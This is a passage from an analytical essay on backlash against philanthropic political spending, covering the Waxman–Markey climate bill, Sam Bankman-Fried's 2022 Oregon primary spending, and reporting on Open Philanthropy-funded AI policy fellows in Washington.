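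Skocpol points out that USCAP's corporate members had a stronger bargaining position than its environmental members. A company could negotiate favourable terms inside USCAP while also paying dues to a trade association that lobbied against the bill. The environmental leaders had staked their strategy on a deal and couldn't walk away, so they kept making concessions, such as free permits for polluters.

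Other groups tried to persuade the public. The Alliance for Climate Protection, founded by former vice-president Al Gore, spent $115 million on all its activities in 2008 and 2009, according to Nisbet. Clean Energy Works, a coalition that began campaigning just after the House vote, deployed about 200 organisers in 28 states and reportedly spent about $50 million on advertising. *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment* (Guber, 2020) cites estimates of nearly $100 million for the environmental groups' effort to pass the bill. These totals overlap, and nobody has a reliable figure for the whole campaign.

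### Companies, Americans for Prosperity and the Tea Party

Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* reports that companies spent over $700 million lobbying for or against the bill, about 14% of all US lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010. Prominent opponents included the US Chamber of Commerce, ExxonMobil and Koch Industries. Opponents ran advertisements that called the bill "cap and tax" and warned that it would raise each family's energy costs by up to $3,100 a year. The bill was easy to attack, since only 24% of respondents to a May 2009 poll said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

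Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group funded by the brothers Charles and David Koch, pressed politicians more directly by asking them to sign a pledge against climate taxes, which made any later compromise look like a broken promise. Skocpol reports that many of the Koch-supported Republicans who joined key House committees in 2011 had signed pledges to oppose cap and trade. Fred Upton, a moderate, wanted to remain in line to chair the committee responsible for energy. He renounced his earlier statements that climate change was a serious problem and joined Americans for Prosperity in suing to stop the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from regulating greenhouse gases.

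The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, began in February 2009 after a television commentator attacked the new Obama administration's plan to help homeowners with their mortgages. It grew to about 900 local groups, with encouragement from Fox News and national organisations including Americans for Prosperity. In August 2009 its members confronted Democrats at public meetings over the climate bill and health reform, which Congress was also considering. In 2010 Tea Party voters and donors defeated several long-serving Republicans in primaries, including Mike Castle of Delaware, who had supported cap and trade. Senator John McCain, who had sponsored earlier cap-and-trade bills, faced a primary challenge from a conservative radio host and stayed away from the Senate negotiations.

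### Two explanations of the defeat

Skocpol points out that the bill needed Republican votes in the Senate. Overcoming a filibuster took 60 of the 100 senators, and some Democrats from coal and oil states were certain to oppose the bill, as 44 Democrats had in the House. USCAP's leaders thought they could win Republican votes, but congressional Republicans had been moving away from environmental policy for almost twenty years. On the voting scores kept by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, the gap between the parties in Congress grew from 29 points in 1990 to 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. McCain's scores from 2007 to 2009 were even lower than those of his party's leaders. Skocpol argues that an agreement among insiders could not have overcome this without organised voters outside Washington pressing for it.

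To support this, Skocpol compares the climate campaign with the one for health reform, which became law in March 2010 despite the same recession and protesters. Foundations had helped build Health Care for America Now, a network of unions and local groups that raised $47 million and worked across dozens of states. When a Republican won a special election in Massachusetts in January 2010 and the health bill seemed likely to fail, the network kept pressing House Democrats to finish it. The climate campaign had no equivalent. David Roberts agrees with much of this in Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight*, and blames environmentalists for replying very little while opponents attacked the climate bill for months in the summer of 2009.

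The comparison with health reform is useful, but Skocpol's own vote count weakens it. Democrats passed health reform without a single Republican vote in the Senate, so a network that pressed wavering Democrats could decide the outcome. A similar climate network might have saved a few Democratic votes, but it would still have needed Republicans who feared losing a general election more than a primary. There is also a risk of over-explaining the climate bill's failure. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) argues that failure is the default outcome for US legislation, so a bill can fail without any large strategic error by its supporters.

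Nisbet's explanation begins with money. Many environmentalists blamed the defeat on richer opponents, and he thought the figures for 2009 told a different story.

| 2009 | Environmental groups and allies | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Groups' total revenue | $1.7bn | $907m |
| Groups' estimated climate and energy spending | $394m | $259m |
| Share free of tax-law limits on lobbying | 19% | about two-thirds |
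| Lobbying on all issues, including allied companies | $229m | $272m |

US tax law restricts lobbying by charities but not by trade associations. Applying the shares in the third row to the climate spending in the second gives environmental groups about $75 million that they could use freely for lobbying, and their opponents about $170 million. Environmental groups therefore spent more on climate overall but had less than half as much unrestricted money for lobbying, the spending that bears most directly on a bill.

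Critics concentrated on the last row, which counts the entire lobbying budgets of companies that supported cap and trade. Grist and the Center for Progressive Reform both objected that General Electric and BP lobbied on many other subjects. Nisbet had warned that the totals were meant to indicate each side's capacity for influence, not its spending on the bill. The opponents' total has the same problem, since the Chamber of Commerce also lobbied on many other issues in 2009. Brulle, the sociologist who studied the think-tank network, had reviewed the report but withdrew his name, according to Grist's *A leading expert withdraws his name from Climate Shift report* (2011). He said that Nisbet's own data contradicted the claim that environmental groups had "closed the financial gap". A reanalysis he helped with, described in Grist's *Opponents of climate bill far outspent environmentalists*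 (2011), put opponents ahead by 8 to 1 on lobbying, 4 to 1 on advertising and 10 to 1 on independent election spending. In his revised edition, Nisbet says only that the movement "appears to have narrowed" the gap.

The critics have the better case on who spent more to influence this bill. But Skocpol, who thinks Nisbet considerably overstated the reformers' resources, accepts that they were probably better funded than in any earlier environmental campaign for legislation. Pielke (2011), another of the report's reviewers, thought the accounting dispute mattered less than the environmentalists' decision to spend so much on a strategy he considered doomed. All three doubt that a larger budget alone would have passed the bill. Skocpol instead favours a broader popular movement, while Nisbet favours more support for new energy technology.

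Brulle returned to the subject in 2018 and compared lobbying by sector. *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019) summarises the results. Between 2000 and 2016 climate issues accounted for about 4% of all lobbying expenditure, or over $2 billion. Fossil-fuel, transport and utility companies spent most of it, and their budgets "dwarfed" those of environmental groups and renewable-energy companies. This confirms that environmental groups did only a small share of climate lobbying, but a company's sector doesn't show which side it was on. Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility, was one of the highest spenders on Waxman–Markey and stood to gain from the bill.

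### How much corporate lobbying mattered

In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), Meng and Rode sort companies by what they stood to gain or lose, without relying on their sector or public statements. They use a prediction market where people bet in 2009 and 2010 on whether US cap-and-trade legislation would pass. Under standard assumptions, the price of a bet shows what chance the bettors gave the bill at that moment.

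The next step was to see how each listed company's shares moved when that chance changed. Suppose, in a made-up example, that the market's estimate rises from 40% to 50% and a company's shares fall by 0.3% relative to what they would otherwise have done. At that rate, going from no chance of enactment to certainty would lower the company's value by about 3%. Companies whose shares tended to rise with the bill's chances were expected gainers, and those whose shares tended to fall were expected losers.

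The expected losers included Ford, which had joined the environmental groups' coalition, and Walmart, which Nisbet lists among the bill's corporate supporters. Either the share-price estimates are wrong for these companies, which is possible for any single firm, or companies sometimes supported a bill that investors expected to hurt them. The second possibility fits Skocpol's description of USCAP as a coalition that a company might join to limit its losses.

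Meng and Rode then matched the estimates to federal lobbying records and found that companies with more to gain or lose spent more. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from the University of Chicago energy institute where Rode works, says the expected gainers outspent the expected losers, while Gabbatiss describes the sums as comparable. On either account, higher spending by the expected losers does not explain the bill's failure.

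To estimate how lobbying spending affected the bill's chances, the two economists fitted a contest model in which a dollar from one side can have more influence than a dollar from the other. They concluded that the losers' lobbying was more effective than the gainers', and that corporate lobbying overall lowered the bill's chance of enactment from 55% to 42%. This drop of 13 percentage points is the net effect of both sides' lobbying, and the gainers' lobbying raised the chance, so the losers' lobbying alone must have lowered it by more than 13 points.

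Earlier research had estimated that the emissions the bill would have prevented would cause $467 billion of damage worldwide, in 2018 dollars. The dollar figure is 13 per cent of that, or about $60 billion. It is an expected cost, and it does not subtract what companies would have paid to cut their emissions. An earlier version of the study, summarised by Rode, estimated a fall of up to 12 points and a cost of $45 billion. Those numbers imply total damage of about $375 billion, so the two versions differ mainly in their estimates of the climate damage.

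Meng and Rode suggest three possible reasons why the losers lobbied more effectively. They may have been better at organising collectively, at finding out what the bill would do to them, or at combining this lobbying with lobbying on related issues. The data can't show which of these mattered most. The Senate's rules are another obvious possible reason, because supporters needed 60 votes, so opponents could block the bill by keeping 41 senators from agreeing to it.

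The estimates depend heavily on the bettors' judgment. If Skocpol is right that Republican votes were never available, 42% was far too high, and both bettors and lobbyists misjudged a bill that was likely to fail anyway. Lobbying would then have changed the bill's chances by less than 13 points. Lobbying and campaign money may also have been part of the reason the Republican votes were unavailable, in which case a study of spending on one bill would miss their earlier influence.

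### Buying off opponents with permits

Cap and trade gives legislators an unusual way to weaken opposition. The total number of permits determines how far emissions fall, and legislators can decide separately who gets permits free and who has to buy them. A free permit is worth money because its owner can sell it. Giving more free permits to a company that expects to lose from the bill reduces its loss, and so its reason to lobby against the bill, without changing the limit on emissions. Meng and Rode estimate that targeting free permits better at opposing companies could have raised the bill's chance of passing.

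In the simple contest model, cutting the opponents' stake from $400 million to $300 million raises a $16 million campaign's chance of success from 20% to 23%. Without that cut, the advocates would have to spend about $5 million more for the same improvement. The benefit could be larger if the cut kept some opponents from organising at all.

Waxman–Markey already gave away many permits, so the proposal mainly concerns who should have received them. In practice, legislators would have had to reward the companies that fought hardest, which gives every company a reason to threaten a fight. Permits given to companies also can't fund rebates to households. Skocpol thinks the bill was vulnerable partly because it consisted of deals among organisations and offered ordinary families no visible benefit. Giving more permits to opposing companies might have reduced some lobbying but strengthened the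 Tea Party's argument against the bill. Meng and Rode acknowledge that such a policy could be unpopular and have unintended political effects.

### Opposition to the bill and opposition to the campaign

Meng and Rode measured the effect of corporate lobbying, but their method could not measure how much of that lobbying philanthropy provoked. All the companies in the study faced the same bill and the same environmental campaign, so comparing them shows how spending varied with a company's stake. The results fit the view that companies were responding to the policy threat. But if the foundations' money had caused every company to lobby somewhat harder, for example by making the bill more likely to pass, the comparison would not have detected it.

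The study suggests a rough limit on one part of the damage. Even in the implausible case that philanthropy provoked all the corporate lobbying, that lobbying reduced the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%, a drop of a little under a quarter. The limit doesn't cover advertising, Americans for Prosperity or the Tea Party. The share-price method also can't classify Koch Industries or the Chamber of Commerce, because neither has publicly traded shares.

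Skocpol makes the stronger claim that the attempt to pass the bill "did much to provoke and mobilize fierce enemies" and left them better prepared for later fights. The timing supports part of this. Opponents' lobbying and advertising surged soon after the House vote, when the bill had become a serious threat, and after the 2010 elections House Republicans tried to take away powers the EPA already had. But much of Skocpol's other evidence shows opponents organising before the bill existed. The think tanks had been at work since the 1990s, and the Tea Party began over mortgages. She also attributes the Democrats' losses in 2010 largely to the weak economy and low turnout among their supporters, and says environmental issues were not high on most voters' agendas.

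The campaign for health reform had the grassroots network that Skocpol wanted for climate, yet the Tea Party attacked health reform at the same meetings and with at least as much anger. A better network probably would have helped environmentalists respond to the protests, but it is very unlikely that it would have prevented them.

Critics accuse Gore more often than any other advocate of provoking opposition. Nisbet argues that he helped to polarise the issue by combining climate warnings with attacks on Republicans. But most of the gap between the parties in Congress had opened by 2000, six years before Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* appeared. The film may have had more effect on conservative media. Skocpol cites research by the political scientist Frederick Mayer on television coverage in February 2007, when the film won two Academy Awards and the IPCC published a major report. Fox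 News covered the report neutrally early in the evening of 2 February, but later that night ran stories about exaggeration and political bias, often with Gore as the target. Fox News ran 190 climate stories that year, up from 39 the year before, and Republican voters became much more sceptical. Nisbet attributes the fall in public concern more to rising unemployment, but the fall began in 2007, before the recession.

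In one clear case, opponents used the advocates' budget to raise their own. In 2008, Gore announced that the Alliance for Climate Protection would spend $300 million over three years on a campaign of mass persuasion. According to Nisbet, the Coalition for Clean Coal, an industry group, cited the expected $100 million a year when it asked its members for more money, and increased its advertising budget to $31 million in 2009. Nisbet doesn't say how much it would have raised otherwise. Gore's group spent only $34 million on advertising that year, about a third of the amount the coalition had cited.

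## Pandemic-preparedness money in a 2022 congressional primary

Coal companies and utilities had a lot to lose from a limit on carbon, so it is hard to tell how much of their opposition environmentalists provoked. This is easier to judge for pandemic preparedness, which mostly means public spending on vaccines, tests and disease surveillance, so no industry had much reason to fight it. Even so, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried met fierce opposition in 2022 when his super PAC, Protect Our Future, spent over $11 million on a Democratic primary in Oregon. Its candidate, Carrick Flynn, ran on pandemic prevention and lost by a wide margin.

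### Guarding Against Pandemics

Bankman-Fried made his fortune with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of the wealthiest donors in effective altruism. He also funded Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group run by his brother Gabe. The American Prospect reports that Gabe Bankman-Fried wanted the United States to be able to design and approve a vaccine within 100 days of identifying an outbreak. For COVID-19, that would have meant a vaccine by May 2020.

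The brothers began lobbying Congress for $30 billion for pandemic preparedness in the summer of 2021, according to Theodore Schleifer's reporting for Puck, excerpted on Election Law Blog. That year's main spending bill included far less, and Senator Joe Manchin then blocked the whole bill. There is little sign that anyone campaigned against the pandemic money. The request seems to have failed because few voters were asking for it and legislators needed something to cut.

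The group also lobbied on smaller measures, including several appropriations bills and the PREVENT Pandemics Act, sponsored by Senator Patty Murray, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Guarding Against Pandemics*. Congress later enacted parts of Murray's bill in the 2023 budget, which created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness, as Healio's *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?* (2024) explains. The group probably deserves only a little of the credit, because Murray chaired the Senate's health committee, and a lobbying filing shows that a group took an interest in a bill but not whether it had any influence.

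The Bankman-Fried brothers also pursued their goals through elections. NBC News' *Brothers behind Democrats' 'crypto PAC' say they're actually pandemic-focused* describes how they divided the work to comply with campaign-finance law. Guarding Against Pandemics vetted and endorsed candidates from both parties. Protect Our Future, a super PAC run by Democratic operatives, then campaigned for some of the endorsed Democrats. FEC data in OpenSecrets' *Bankman-Fried, Sam* show that Sam gave the super PAC $9 million on 4 February 2022 and another $4 million on 15 March.

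### The race in Oregon's 6th district

The 6th district was new, so it had no incumbent, and nine Democrats sought the nomination. Flynn, a first-time candidate, had grown up poor in small-town Oregon, studied law at Yale and worked at Oxford and Georgetown universities before returning to the state in 2020. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator and the daughter of a Mexican immigrant, was the early favourite of many Democratic groups.

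On 22 February, Protect Our Future reported its first spending for Flynn, nearly $1.4 million in one day, according to ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*. A rival's campaign manager immediately attacked the donor, saying that "a tax-dodging billionaire in the Bahamas has no place in Oregon politics", as quoted in Willamette Week's *Cryptocurrency Billionaire’s Political Action Committee Spends Early and Big* (2022). By 9 April the super PAC had spent about $5 million, and Salem Reporter's *House Democrats’ PAC buys ads for Carrick Flynn in CD6* called its advertisements "inescapable".

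A second committee, Justice Unites Us, spent $846,000 on canvassing for Flynn. Its stated mission was to support Asian Americans in politics, though Flynn is white. Reporting rules let it withhold the source of the money until after the primary. The donor turned out to be Protect Our Future, according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022).

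The race became a national story on 11 April, when House Majority PAC began buying advertisements for Flynn. This super PAC is closely tied to the House Democratic leadership, then under Speaker Nancy Pelosi, and usually waits to spend until voters have chosen a nominee. *National Democrats appear to be picking a favorite* (VanderHart, 2022) reports that six of the other candidates, including Salinas, condemned the decision in a joint statement that day. Five of them held a joint press conference the next day. Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon, who had not endorsed anyone, called the intervention "flat-out wrong".

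Flynn's rivals suspected that Bankman-Fried had paid for House Majority PAC's support, but they couldn't show this at the time. Monahan (2022), in *Nancy Pelosi’s House Majority PAC Received $6 Million From Crypto Billionaire*, later reported that he had given the committee $6 million on 4 April, a week before its support for Flynn became public. That was most of what it raised that month. The timing strongly suggests a connection, though the committee may also have thought that Flynn was going to win. The best explanation Rodriguez (2022) quotes from the committee, in *‘A slap in the face’: House Dems’ super PAC sparks Latino backlash*, is that backing Flynn was a step towards a Democratic majority.

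BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, had already endorsed Salinas, and on 25 April it announced $1 million of advertising for her (CHC BOLD PAC, 2022). Protect Our Future responded in the last week of the campaign with about $936,000 of material attacking her. It had not attacked an opponent in any of its earlier races, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto Billionaire’s Super PAC Goes Negative in Final Days* (2022).

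| Committee | Spending in the primary | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Our Future | $11.39m | Flynn |
| House Majority PAC | $0.94m | Flynn |
| Justice Unites Us | $0.85m | Flynn |
| BOLD PAC | $1.03m | Salinas |
| LCV Victory Fund (environmental) | $0.20m | Salinas |

Most of these figures come from FEC data in ProPublica's *Oregon’s 6th District House Race*. The Hill's *Hispanic Caucus takes a victory lap after underdog win in Oregon* (2022) gives a higher figure for BOLD PAC's spending, $1.4 million. By either figure, outside groups spent at least eight times as much for Flynn as for Salinas.

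Salinas won on 17 May with 26,101 of 70,979 votes, or 36.8%, according to the official *May 17, 2022, Primary Election Abstract of Votes*. Flynn came second with 13,052, or 18.4%. Total spending in support of Flynn, including the $1.15 million his own campaign spent, came to about $1,100 for each vote he received.

Under the simple contest formula, Flynn's side would have had roughly a 90% chance of winning with that share of the outside money. A dollar spent for Flynn clearly did much less than a dollar spent for Salinas. The opponents' budget was too small to explain the result, so any serious damage from the backlash must have come through the publicity or voters' own dislike of the spending.

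### What the opponents objected to

The main objections were to party intervention and the motives behind Flynn's funding, not to pandemic policy. On 11 April, CHC BOLD PAC (2022) complained that House Majority PAC was spending against a highly qualified Latina in a state that had never sent a Latino to Congress. The six candidates objected to party leaders choosing a nominee for Oregon's voters. They also asked what the source of the money behind Flynn wanted "in exchange".

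The brothers' lobbying had the same donor and cause as the election spending, and the $30 billion of federal money it sought was a much bigger policy change than one House seat. Yet the lobbying seems to have met mostly indifference, while the election spending united six competing candidates, a senator and the Hispanic Caucus's campaign arm against it. If a threat from pandemic policy had driven the opposition, the lobbying would probably have drawn more of it.

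The comparison is imperfect because elections always create opponents. Only one candidate can win a nomination, so $11 million for Flynn threatened the careers of eight other people, whatever his platform. A bill to fund vaccine research doesn't threaten anyone's career in the same way. So part of the hostility came from the choice to spend on a contested primary, and a less controversial donor would have faced some of it too.

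It is also unclear how much of BOLD PAC's spending the Flynn campaign provoked. The Hill reports that the group had recruited Salinas and helped to build a campaign before Protect Our Future entered the race, so it would probably have spent something anyway. But it decided to spend heavily only after House Majority PAC intervened, and it then ran its largest independent campaign for a single candidate. In 2020 it had chosen not to turn a similar primary in San Diego, where the party establishment backed a better-funded rival, into a national fight. Its chairman, Ruben Gallego, said that House Majority PAC "overplayed their hand in thinking that we wouldn't respond". Most of the extra million dollars therefore looks like a response to House Majority PAC, which might well have stayed out of the race without Bankman-Fried's money.

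Salinas also treated the intervention as the last of several provocations, saying in The Hill's *Democrats rebel against leadership super PAC in expensive Oregon primary* that the writing had been on the wall for a while and "this tipped all of us over". By then Protect Our Future had been on television for seven weeks. BOLD PAC already had staff, donors and a candidate, so it could respond within two weeks.

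### A weak candidate or the wrong donor

Flynn might have lost even without a backlash. The Wallowa County Chieftain's *Oregon primary election results provide a lesson in party politics* (2022) observed that Flynn had "almost no local contacts or organized support". Local headlines also noted that Flynn had rarely voted in Oregon. Salinas had endorsements from the governor, a large service workers' union, Planned Parenthood's political arm and dozens of elected Democrats.

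Flynn won between 17% and 20% of the vote in each of the district's five counties, as one might expect of a candidate voters knew mainly from television. Salinas's share ranged from 29% in Marion County to 48% in Clackamas County, near the area she represented in the legislature.

Distrust of the money is harder to measure, but it shaped the coverage. OPB's *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district?* (2022) reported that "pretty much everyone" was wondering why Bankman-Fried was so interested in Flynn. The obvious theory was that he wanted a friendly vote in Congress on cryptocurrency regulation. He had testified to Congress about it, and in January 2022 he gave $2 million to GMI PAC, a cryptocurrency super PAC of the kind that AI companies later copied.

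The theory fits Flynn badly. Flynn had worked on pandemic preparedness, told a local newspaper "I have no background in crypto", and, according to the campaign, had never met Bankman-Fried. A donor who wanted an ally for the crypto industry could have found a more obvious candidate. But the advertisements VanderHart describes were about Flynn's support for seniors and commitment to public service, so viewers who wondered what Bankman-Fried wanted would have learned little about pandemics from them.

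Two comparisons suggest that the link to cryptocurrency was not enough to defeat a candidate. Cody Reynolds, a cryptocurrency investor who signed the joint statement against House Majority PAC, spent $2.7 million and came third with 11%. Protect Our Future also spent $1.9 million on Lucy McBath in Georgia and $1 million on Shontel Brown in Ohio, according to Willamette Week's *Where Else Sam Bankman-Fried Has Scattered His Cryptocurrency Fortune* (2022), and both won their primaries. But they were already members of Congress with their own supporters, and the sums were much smaller. Bankman-Fried's money seems to have been most damaging where voters could see little else of the campaign.

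The money probably still gained Flynn votes overall. Matt West, an Intel engineer in the same race, spent $1.3 million, had no recorded support from outside groups and won 8%. If Flynn would have done about as well on a similar budget, the other $13 million bought roughly ten percentage points. This is a very rough estimate, since West and Flynn differed in many ways, but it suggests that the extra spending had steeply diminishing returns rather than losing him votes overall. Some of the later spending could still have backfired without showing up in this comparison.

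Effective altruists debated the lessons of Flynn's defeat on the movement's online forum. *Some potential lessons from Carrick’s Congressional bid*, posted the day after the primary, argued that Flynn could have done a lot of good in Congress and that what the movement learned might be worth more than the campaign had cost. *EA shouldn’t try to exercise direct political power* later argued that the movement should instead try to influence politicians already in office. Carol Greenough, a Democratic organiser in the district, thought that much of the forum's discussion "lacks basic awareness of what the campaign looked like on the ground" and recommended spending time with committee chairs, who control the agenda.

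Greenough's advice looks better given the history of the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which a committee chair wrote and Congress partly enacted without help from a new member from Oregon. The campaign also had a drawback that the first post could not have included. Salinas won the seat that November, after Protect Our Future had spent nearly a million dollars attacking her, and the cause might later need her vote. *To those who contributed to Carrick Flynn in Oregon CD 6*, written during a tight general election, includes the complaint that Salinas's supporters had already had to "dig deeply in their pockets" to answer the advertisements.

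### After the collapse of FTX

FTX failed in November 2022. A jury later convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from its customers, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Guarding Against Pandemics and Protect Our Future had relied on him for most of their money. Gabe Bankman-Fried stepped down from Guarding Against Pandemics the month FTX failed, according to InfluenceWatch's *Gabe Bankman-Fried*. Protect Our Future had spent $24 million on the 2022 elections, and ProPublica's list of its advertising for that cycle ends in August, so the collapse cut off its future funding but did not interrupt a campaign.

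The reputation of pandemic preparedness also suffered. In December The Washington Times (2022), a conservative newspaper, called Protect Our Future a "personal Democratic Party campaign fund" that its donor had advertised as pandemic preparation. This was partly unfair, since Guarding Against Pandemics endorsed candidates of both parties and Bankman-Fried had funded its lobbying before the super PAC began its campaigns. But the super PAC had backed only Democrats, and far more people had seen its advertisements than had heard of the lobbying. Two years later, OPB (2024) still cited the Oregon race as evidence that outside spending "only goes so far" with local Democrats.

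Whether the scandal changed pandemic policy is much less clear. Congress passed the budget containing parts of the PREVENT Pandemics Act in late December 2022, about six weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. In January 2024 an infectious-disease society's policy chief told Healio that preparedness was still "not quite where we need to be", but blamed Congress's delay in passing that year's funding bills. The $30 billion request had failed while Bankman-Fried was still one of the most sought-after donors in Washington.

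## Reporting on effective-altruist money in Washington, 2023–2024

Open Philanthropy's spending in Washington was less conspicuous than Bankman-Fried's had been in Oregon. The money paid for think-tank research and the salaries of specialists who advised legislators and federal agencies on AI and biosecurity. These grants attracted little public attention until 13 October 2023, when the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon published the first of several articles about them. The hostility that followed needs a different explanation from the hostility in Oregon, because a policy fellowship doesn't threaten anyone's nomination as $11 million of advertising does.

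### Fellowships and research grants

The fellowships began inside the foundation as the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. Open Philanthropy (2022) recommended $2,869,940 for the first cohort, or about $191,000 for each of its 15 fellows, including the cost of running the programme. Its grants page lists every fellow and host. Ten fellows went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. One of the Senate fellows worked for Martin Heinrich, a Democrat who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI.

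The programme then moved to a new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, says in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship because he had no nonprofit of his own. He says they always planned to make it independent, with several funders.

Horizon gives its fellows about ten weeks of part-time, mostly online training in how policymaking works. Fellows then talk with possible hosts, and if both sides agree on a match, Horizon pays for the fellow to work there full time for one or two years. In 2023 most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates earned $70,000. That was far less than technology companies pay, partly because Zwetsloot wanted people who would later accept an ordinary government salary. The host gets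 a specialist without paying the salary, and the host and fellow agree on what the fellow will work on.

Horizon was slow to become financially independent of its first funder. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a database entry drawn from tax filings, lists $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023 and only $140,000 from all other donors. The large grant probably covered several years, since Horizon had spent just $2.66 million in its first year as a separate organisation. The list may also miss gifts from individuals. Even so, Open Philanthropy's backers were Horizon's main funders in 2023.

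The research grants were larger. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that studies AI and national security, received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). That was almost all of its funding. RAND, a much older research organisation that does a lot of work for the federal government, received $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks, according to a letter to RAND from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), written by Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican.

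Jason Matheny connected all of these organisations. He founded CSET, held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and then became head of RAND. He also served on Horizon's advisory board and on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the AI company Anthropic. Some overlap was likely because few people in Washington knew much about AI policy in those years, but the extent of it made the accusation that these organisations formed a network easy to believe.

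### The articles

Bordelon's first article reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter, summarises where they worked. Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI, each had a fellow. Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI developers, had one who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked in the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and for two congressional committees involved in drafting AI rules.

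In later interviews, Zwetsloot defended the fellows' independence and did not dispute where they worked. The placements show that people paid with Open Philanthropy's money had access to important offices. Lazzaro goes further and describes the foundation as "covertly wielding influence across Washington", but gives no example of a provision that a fellow wrote or changed. Some fellows plausibly did influence bills, since that is much of what congressional staff do. It is much harder to tell whether they moved those bills in a direction their employers hadn't already chosen.

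The evidence of influence is stronger for RAND. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. In mid-December Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the part of the order containing these requirements. RAND's spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Matheny had claimed more at an internal meeting that October, saying that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

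RAND therefore contributed to the order, but it's not clear how different the order would have been without RAND. Cruz pointed out that the order adopted all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee that September. But the official made them at a public hearing, and the White House may have favoured some of them already. Government officials also ask outside experts for drafts on many subjects. In DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), RAND defended itself by saying that it researches important topics and shares the results.

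Another of Bordelon's articles, from around the end of 2023, described a culture clash between the effective altruists arriving in Washington and people who already worked there on AI and biosecurity. VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* repeats its best-known line, an anonymous biosecurity researcher's description of the EA-linked funders as "an epic infiltration". The remark is good evidence of resentment, but one unnamed person's description is little evidence of what the newcomers did. VentureBeat's reporter had separately interviewed three people about the security of AI models and found that all three had close ties to EA. If one funder supports much of a small field, a reporter who interviews its experts will keep finding that funder's grantees, whether or not anyone has coordinated them.

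In February 2024 Bordelon reported that two nonprofits concerned with extinction risk, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy, had registered their first lobbyists. US lobbyists must disclose their clients, so this was about the most open way to seek influence, but the headline still called the groups "AI Doomsayers Funded by Billionaires".

Private funding of people who do government work was enough to draw critical coverage from Politico, even when EA's unusual beliefs were not involved. In 2022 it reported that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was helping to pay for staff in the White House science office. In December 2023 Bordelon wrote about congressional AI fellows whose programme, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, had money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies.

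### Extinction risk and current harms

Some critics wanted more AI regulation but feared that a focus on extinction would draw attention away from problems AI was already causing, such as discrimination. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told Politico that there was a push to treat long-term risk as the only thing worth caring about.

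Zwetsloot replied that Horizon takes no policy positions and that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off". Fellows had worked on auditing AI tools for equity, on technology infrastructure in Africa and on biotechnology research in Russia. One had helped run the government's free COVID test and mask programme. Horizon also says it refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows' views varied widely, and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

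Open Philanthropy gave a similar account of its other grants. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, it was uncertain which policies would help, so it funded people who disagreed about the risks and the remedies.

These replies answer the suggestion that the donor told fellows what to think, but they are weaker against the milder charge that the donor had influence just by choosing the subjects. Open Philanthropy paid for the first cohort because AI and biosecurity were among its priorities, and nearly all of Horizon's fellows in 2023 had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. A senator's office that couldn't afford an AI specialist could get one through Horizon, but it may have had no similar way to get an expert on, say, how automation affects warehouse workers. Over several years, this could change what Congress pays attention to without anyone giving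 instructions.

The Biden order is some evidence against the stronger claim that concern about catastrophic risks displaced concern about current harms. Cruz attacked the order partly for its concern with "societal harms" and linked it to government efforts against online misinformation. Critics on the left had accused effective altruists of neglecting such near-term issues. Critics on the left and right drew on much of the same reporting but disagreed about what the donors had achieved.

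Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) made another complaint from the left, that EA-linked think tanks were using their access to the Biden administration to promote an AI arms race. This charge has more evidence behind it than most of the others. The administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and Ben Buchanan, who had come to the White House from CSET, was one of the policy's main architects. Horizon's own profiles of its fellows describe one who worked on "supporting export controls" at a House committee and another who researched them at the agency that administers them. But national-security officials with no connection to EA also wanted these controls, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole policy to the grants.

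### Licences and the AI companies

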